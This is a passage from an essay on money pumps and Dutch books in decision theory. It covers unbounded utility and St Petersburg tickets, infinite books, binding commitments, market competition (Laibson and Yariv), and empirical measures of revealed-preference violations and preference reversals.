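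As with A and D, the man ends up with worse chances. The fresh ticket might pay more than the old one, but by his own standards, reducing every prize by $1 clearly makes a ticket worse.

Each swap looks like an improvement once he knows what his ticket has paid. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because his expected utility is infinite both before and after, so comparing the two doesn't show that he is no worse off.

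The trick also works without comparing an infinite expectation with a finite sum. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe two tickets, A and B, whose values are always neighbouring powers of 2. For every n from 0 upwards, there is a chance of ⅛ × (¾)ⁿ that A is worth $2ⁿ and B twice as much, and the same chance of the reverse. If A is worth $8, B is worth $16 with a chance of 3/7 and $4 with a chance of 4/7, which averages about $9.14. B is worth more than A on average whatever A's value is, and since the tickets are symmetrical, A is also worth more than B on average whatever B's value is.

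In one version of the game, an official tells the player what A is worth and offers to swap its value for B's, charging a cent. The official then erases the player's memory of A's value, tells him what B is worth, and offers to swap back for another cent. The player accepts both times and ends up two cents poorer, though each offer had a finite and positive expected gain when he accepted it.

### Committing in advance, or caring less about huge prizes

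Both men could avoid the loss by committing themselves beforehand. The man with the St Petersburg ticket could promise to keep whatever it pays, and the player could promise not to swap. But they will want to break the promise as soon as they hear a number. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that people who can bind themselves should do so, and that those who can't are not irrational but lose money because they lack that ability.

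In the discussion under *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, Ben Millwood complained about frustrating one's own later choices, and MichaelStJules pointed out in reply that unbounded utility functions lead to similar problems.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) rejects the principle behind this defence, that leading people to disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if it happens only when they can't bind themselves. He argues that the principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. It would help a defender of cyclic preferences, since a gambler who could bind herself to refuse every offer would also escape the Upfront Money Pump.

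The man would need no promises if his utility had a ceiling. Suppose money beyond $1,024 is worth nothing to him. The first ten prizes still contribute $1 each to the value of the ticket, but all the larger prizes together contribute only $1, so he values the ticket at $11. A ticket with reduced prizes is worth about $10 to him. He trades winnings of $2, $4 or $8 for it but keeps $16 or more, which is better for him than always keeping his winnings. If utility has both a ceiling and a floor, expected utilities are finite and the earlier proof applies.

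Requiring a ceiling on utility restricts what an agent may care about, which Arntzenius and colleagues don't want to do. They imagine Methuselah, who would give up a sure dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, provided the extra life was long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but his utility must be unbounded.

Gustafsson's argument for expected utility covers only gambles with finitely many possible results, so it doesn't apply to St Petersburg tickets. He notes that extending the theory to infinitely many results requires another principle. If two gambles divide the chances in the same way, and the first gives a result at least as preferred as the second's in every case, then the first gamble must be at least as preferred overall.

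This principle rules out the man's preferences. He prefers the reduced ticket to every prize ($2, $4, $8 and so on). By the principle, he should like the reduced ticket at least as much as a gamble that gives him those prizes with chances of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. But that gamble is the full ticket, which he prefers to the reduced one. Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore say that he ought to keep some prize. Arntzenius and colleagues instead accept that what he prefers now may not match what he expects to prefer later, even though he knows he will stay rational. They admit that such results are strange.

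### Infinitely many bets

With infinitely many bets, a trader can also arrange a loss in every state. Vann McGee designed such a book in 1999, and the post *Trust in Bayes* describes his paper as purporting to show that anyone with an unbounded utility function is vulnerable to one. Arntzenius and colleagues present McGee's book using a coin tossed until it lands tails.

| Bet | Loses | Wins |
|---|---|---|
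| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails comes on toss 1 |
| 2 | $4 if tails comes on toss 1 | $9 if it comes on toss 2 |
| 3 | $10 if tails comes on toss 2 | $21 if it comes on toss 3 |
| 4 | $22 if tails comes on toss 3 | $45 if it comes on toss 4 |

The series continues in the same way. Every bet is favourable to someone who values each dollar equally. Bet 2, for example, has an expected gain of ¼ × 9 − ½ × 4 = 25 cents. But if he takes them all, he loses $1 no matter when tails comes, because each win is $1 smaller than the loss on the next bet. If tails never comes, he loses $1 on bet 1.

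The expected gains are $1.50, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, and they add up to $2. Yet someone who takes every bet always loses $1. No finite part of the series guarantees a loss. Someone who takes only the first ten bets will probably lose $1, but he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning $3,069, so his expected gain is just under $2. Each bet he adds raises that expected gain.

People whose probabilities pass de Finetti's test for any finite set of bets can also lose to an infinite book. In another of Arntzenius and colleagues' examples, God picks one of infinitely many planets, and the angel Gabriel gives each the same infinitesimal chance. Satan offers Gabriel a bet on every planet. In the nth bet, Gabriel pays $2 if God picks the nth planet and otherwise receives $1/2ⁿ. He is practically certain to win any one of these bets. If he accepts them all, he loses $2 on one and wins less than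 $1 in total on the rest.

Some people would respond by requiring probabilities to be countably additive, which means that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them happens, as Gabriel's do not. De Finetti denied that rationality requires countable additivity. Arntzenius and colleagues think that infinite Dutch books have no force, because they assume that someone who finds every bet in a package favourable is committed to the whole package. That assumption was already doubtful for two bets in the bus fare example, and here it fails even for people who value every dollar equally.

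### When a refusal ends the series

A ceiling on utility doesn't prevent every loss of this kind. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat whatever she takes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. She cares most about staying and second about eating as much apple as possible. There is only one apple, so her utility can have a ceiling.

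She is better off taking piece 1 whatever she does about the other pieces. If she takes finitely many others, adding piece 1 does no harm, and if she takes infinitely many, she will have to leave anyway. The same is true of every other piece, so if she decides about each separately, she takes them all.

If Eve can choose a whole set of pieces at once, she should take some large finite number. There is no best number, since one more piece is always better, but almost anything is better than expulsion. The case is harder when Satan offers the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within an hour. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that if Eve can't bind herself, and is sure that taking or refusing one piece won't affect what she does about later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece.

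Even a strong resolution might not save her. Jamie Dreier pointed out that if she has an independent one in ten million chance of giving in at each later piece, she is practically certain to take infinitely many pieces.

Gustafsson argues that expected utility maximisers who look ahead need not lose in such cases. In his Infinite Money Pump, an agent starts with A and can trade it for A with some extra money, then for A with more money, and so on. She can stop at any point and keep what she has. If she accepts every offer, she must return all the money and pay extra, which leaves her with A−.

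Suppose rationality required the agent to accept every trade. At the first offer, she could then predict that accepting would lead to A− and refusing would leave her with A. Accepting would therefore be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Gustafsson uses this argument to answer Arntzenius and colleagues, and notes that it doesn't require the agent to bind herself or influence her later choices.

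The answer seems right for his case but not for Eve's. In the Infinite Money Pump, refusing an offer ends the trading, so the agent can secure A by refusing at once. But when Eve refuses a piece, Satan offers her the next one. If she expects to take all the later pieces whatever she does now, refusing piece 1 only means she leaves the Garden having eaten less apple, so the contradiction never arises. Rabinowicz's trader used the same device against the gambler with the dice by repeating the offers she refused.

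The difference also reverses the effect of small chances. Gustafsson suggests that an agent who can randomise might refuse each offer in his pump with some tiny probability. If that probability is one in a million, she is practically certain to stop eventually, and on average she will accept about a million improvements first. A single refusal is enough to save her, whereas Eve has to refuse all but finitely many pieces.

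For agents who can't randomise, Gustafsson tentatively recommends walking away with A. A plan to stop after some huge number of trades would be arbitrary, so the agent would see no reason to stop when the time came and would keep trading. By walking away she misses a sure gain, but he thinks everyone in this situation must miss some gain, because there is always a larger one. He therefore treats paying for what one could have kept for free as a sign of irrationality, but not missing out on a sure benefit. Wentworth and Lorell's complaint about the agent who kept the mushroom pizza would need more than the fact that it missed a sure improvement, if perfectly consistent agents can't always avoid that either.

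## Markets, rival traders and evidence from real buyers

In the examples so far, the trader has had no rivals. Only the dean could offer the candidate a professorship, so the candidate paid the dean's price. Laibson (2018) uses apples to show why rivals matter in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, a lecture on how markets affect people who make mistakes. Someone who wrongly believes that an apple will save his life might value one at $10 million, but the mistake costs him nothing because shops charge everyone the same price for apples. If he believes that only one farm's apples will save him, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge him far more.

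Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a general result of this kind in *Safety in Markets*. They show that no consumer in a competitive equilibrium takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with. They call such a series a Dutch book, although the trades come one after another, as in a money pump. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone trades at the same prices and buys what they think best at those prices, and supply matches demand. The result holds even if consumers are badly wrong about how they will behave later. Their preferences may also change over time, but they must be time-separable, meaning that the value of a plan is the sum of separate values for what it provides at each date.

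### One trader or many

In Laibson's example, a woman has food for three days and two chances to trade. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the kilos she will eat on each day. On the first day she ranks plans by

ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃,

so she wants equal amounts on the second and third days. But on the second day she ranks what is left by

ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃,

so she wants twice as much that day as on the third. She is naive, in that she doesn't foresee this change. The table shows how many kilos she has for each of the three days.

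| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A trader with no rivals makes each offer just good enough for her to accept. On the first day she gives up about 0.17 kilos of food for a more even split, and on the second day she gives up another 0.16 to make it uneven again. She ends up with less food on every day. If competition forces traders to exchange a kilo for a kilo, she makes the same two changes of plan and ends up with the food she started with.

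At fixed prices, each trade exchanges things of equal value, so the total value of her food never changes. If she ended up with less on one day and no more on the others, that total would have fallen. She would have had to give some food away, which a naive person who always wants more would never do. This argument requires prices to stay fixed. As Selden and Wei (2015) explain in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, the theorem assumes that consumers correctly expect the later prices.

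Even the single trader in this example can't exploit a woman who foresees her own choices. She knows that she will split whatever is left two to one, so an even split doesn't appeal to her. The least she would accept in a trade is the food she already has.

But foresight can also give someone a reason to throw things away. Selden and Wei describe a counterexample of Laibson and Yariv's with preferences that aren't time-separable. On the first day, the woman cares only about how much she will have on the third. On the second, she ranks plans by

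ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂,

where α is between 0 and 1. For illustration, let α be ½, measure the amounts in tens of loaves, and let a loaf cost the same on either later day. If she eats nothing on the first day and keeps six loaves, she will eat two on the second day and leave four for the third. If she keeps only five, she will leave all five. She therefore does better, by her first-day standards, if she throws a loaf away.

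With time-separable preferences this can't happen in a three-day case, provided more food on any day is always better but each extra kilo adds less than the last. Extra food on the second day then increases what she eats on both remaining days, so she has no reason to get rid of it. Selden and Wei prove that some other preferences also rule it out, including some that aren't time-separable, if a single unchanging utility function would lead to the same purchases. Such a theorem also needs an equilibrium to describe, and Gabrieli and Ghosal show that one can fail to exist when preferences change over time.

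Avoiding a Dutch book in Laibson and Yariv's sense doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose the woman starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 kilos of food for the three days and does foresee her choices. She would like to keep these amounts, but she knows that on the second day she would trade the remaining 2 and 1.5 kilos for 2.33 and 1.17. So she trades on the first day and ends up with 3, 2 and 1. By her standards on each of the three days, this is worse than what she started with. It doesn't count as a Dutch book because she has more to eat on the first day. Laibson points out that a binding commitment could prevent this outcome, but only if no third party helped her undo the commitment.

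### Rival exploiters and strict cycles

The theorem doesn't cover strict cycles, because no utility function represents them. On each day, the woman has a utility function and ranks all her options consistently, but her first-day and second-day rankings conflict. Rabinowicz's married couple similarly lost money because husband and wife wanted different things. The gambler with the three dice has cyclic preferences at a single moment, so the theorem doesn't apply to her.

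Gustafsson remarks that competition lowers each exploiter's profit but does not protect the exploited agent. Whether this contradicts Laibson and Yariv depends on what happens to the fee.

Suppose shops buy and sell die A at $10, die B at $12 and die C at $11. The gambler pays $1 to swap A for C and another $1 to swap C for B, then gets $2 back when she swaps B for A. She can repeat this circuit without losing anything, and the same is true at any fixed prices, because the payments cancel out. Now suppose it costs a shop one cent to arrange a swap. Competition can't push the fee below that for long, so she pays three cents a round. If she keeps swapping, she will eventually run out of money, although no shop has made a profit.

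Yariv and Laibson (2004) had found something similar in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*. They concluded that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people are mistaken about their own future behaviour. The naive woman pays for two trades that return her to 3, 2 and 1 kilos, so she loses what she paid. If she had predicted the second trade, she wouldn't have paid for the first.

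So Gustafsson doesn't conflict with Laibson and Yariv, because they describe different agents. Gustafsson's remark seems right for an agent with a strict cycle wherever trading costs something. And if he is right that one possible pump is enough to show that the gambler is irrational, competition doesn't change that.

Something like his remark also holds for ordinary customers. Laibson's lecture includes a model he developed with Gabaix, in which banks charge fees that naive customers don't expect. Suppose an account costs $50 to run, and half the customers are naive and pay $60 in fees, while the others avoid the fees with $10 worth of effort. Competition lowers the price of opening an account to $20, at which the banks break even, but the naive customers still pay $80 in total. A bank that charged $50 with no fees couldn't win them over by explaining this, because they could then stay with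 their current bank and avoid the fees, paying the equivalent of $30 ($20 plus $10 of effort). This isn't a money pump, since the naive customers get a bank account for their money, but competition passes the profit from their fees to the more careful customers instead of leaving it with the banks.

### Reading a money pump from receipts

Economists can also look for money pumps in records of what people have bought. In an example from Lanier and colleagues, with coffee and tea as the goods, a man buys one packet of coffee and two of tea in a week when coffee costs $1 a packet and tea costs $2. In the second week the prices are swapped, and he buys two packets of coffee and one of tea. He spends $5 each week, but the other week's basket would have cost him only $4.

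A trader could sell him the baskets he wants at shop prices, while buying the other basket from the shop each week. She would make $2 and end up with the same stock of coffee and tea. If p and x are the prices and purchases in one week and p′ and x′ are those in the other, her profit is

p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x).

With more weeks, the trader can match the baskets to the weeks in any order. The records contain a money pump if some order makes her a profit. In that case, the buyer could have paid less for the same baskets by buying them in a different order.

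Lanier and colleagues explain that no such pump exists if and only if the purchases fit a utility function that is linear in money, so that each dollar always counts the same. This means every purchase maximises U(x) − p·x for the same well-behaved function U. The result is close to the one about price circuits, with baskets in place of dice.

But most people don't value every dollar the same at every level of income. Suppose a woman with perfectly consistent preferences always spends half her income on meat. One week she has $20 and meat costs $5 a kilo, so she buys two kilos. The next week she has $60 and the price is $6, so she buys five. If nothing else has changed in price, the formula gives

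(5 − 6) × (2 − 5) = 3,

so she counts as pumpable for $3. To save that money, she would have had to buy the extra three kilos a week early. They would have cost $15, and she had only $10 left after buying the first two. A money pump in this sense therefore doesn't show that someone has a cycle, or has made any mistake. It may only show that she buys more when she is richer.

For a buyer who really does value every dollar equally, the figure can be read as a measure of waste. Lanier and colleagues prove that the most a trader could extract equals the smallest amount of utility, measured in dollars, that the buyer could have wasted under any well-behaved utility function. They also show that a trader who knows only how often each price and each basket occurs can, in the long run, make as much per week on average as one who foresees everything. The buyer may waste utility because he chooses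 by out-of-date prices, which has nothing to do with what he values.

### How much real households could lose

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) uses a stricter test, which counts only purchases that no ordinary utility function could explain. The man's coffee and tea purchases count because he could have afforded either basket in either week, and so seems to prefer each to the other. The woman's meat purchases don't count because she couldn't have afforded the second week's basket in the first week. The paper's Money Pump Index is the trader's possible profit divided by what the buyer spent in the periods involved. For the man it is $2 out of $10, or 20%.

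They applied it to the grocery purchases of 494 households at four shops in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods and looked at fourteen categories, mostly food but also painkillers.

| | Pairs of periods | Loops of up to four periods |
|---|---|---|
| Households with at least one violation | 395 | 396 |
| Median index | 5.97% | 5.91% |
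| Mean index | 6.22% | 6.09% |
| Median number of violations per household | 2 | 3 |

An index of 6% is about $12.80 of an average month's spending of $213. This loss applies only to the periods that form a violation, so over the whole two years a household with two violating pairs could have lost about $50 out of more than $5,500, or under 1%.

Even this may overstate the problem, because Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, and people sometimes paid less with coupons. When they tested whether price errors of that size could account for the violations, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that every household was rational. The test is lenient by design, but it didn't reject even 5% of cases until they assumed errors only a fifth as large.

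In another check, simulated households spent the same totals as the real ones but divided them among the goods at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 violated the test. Because people choosing at random would almost always pass, passing is weak evidence of coherent preferences. The failures are also harder to interpret, because real households fail about a hundred times as often as random ones.

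The index was higher for older, poorer, less educated and smaller households. The result for smaller households is surprising if violations come from several people with different tastes sharing a budget, like Rabinowicz's couple. Changing tastes don't seem to explain the violations either. The researchers expected larger violations between summer and winter, because demand for ice cream changes, but the average index was 1.52% between those seasons and 2.16% between winter and spring.

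The index adds up the gains at every step of a loop, whereas Afriat's older measure depends on the weakest step. For example, a trader can take almost $90.01 from the gambler who would pay $50, $40 and one cent for her three swaps, but a change of slightly over a cent in one preference would break her cycle. The index is better for measuring how much she could lose, and Afriat's measure is better for measuring how close she is to being consistent.

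Adding up every loop becomes impractical as the number of periods grows. With 26 periods there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible loops, so Echenique and colleagues only considered loops of up to four periods. In a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that the mean and median index are computationally hard to calculate for large datasets.

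Nobody took money from these households. Echenique and colleagues call the trader a "fictional character" and take no position on whether real traders would drive such buyers out of the market.

### People who were really pumped

Psychologists and economists have studied one kind of inconsistency, called preference reversal, that real traders could profit from. Suppose a man can choose between a 90% chance of $4 and a 20% chance of $20. He chooses the safer bet, but says it is worth $3.50 and the long shot is worth $6. If he will buy and sell at those prices, a trader can sell him the long shot for $6, let him swap it for the safer bet he prefers, and buy that back for $3.50, leaving him with no bet and $2.50 poorer.

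This cycle includes money as well as bets. It depends on how he answers two kinds of question and on whether he will buy at the price he named. If he would ask $6 to sell the long shot but pay no more than $3 to buy it, the trader can't start the cycle.

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) report running a money pump on people with reversed preferences, who then changed their choices. This matters for the claim that a trader can continue until the agent's money runs out, which is true only if the agent keeps the same preferences despite the losses.

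Losing money may not be what changes people's minds, since reversals also fade when nobody exploits them. In auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, people show the usual reversals in the first round, but after five rounds their bids generally agree with their choices. Letting people watch the bets play out several times before they decide also removes most reversals. Both results suggest that many people reverse their preferences because they are unfamiliar with the bets or with naming prices for them.

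Other cycles may last longer. Maurice has a reason for each of his preferences about Rome, home and the mountains, and he would still find staying at home cowardly after losing $1.50 to a trader. He might keep all three preferences and learn to ask what the trader will offer next.
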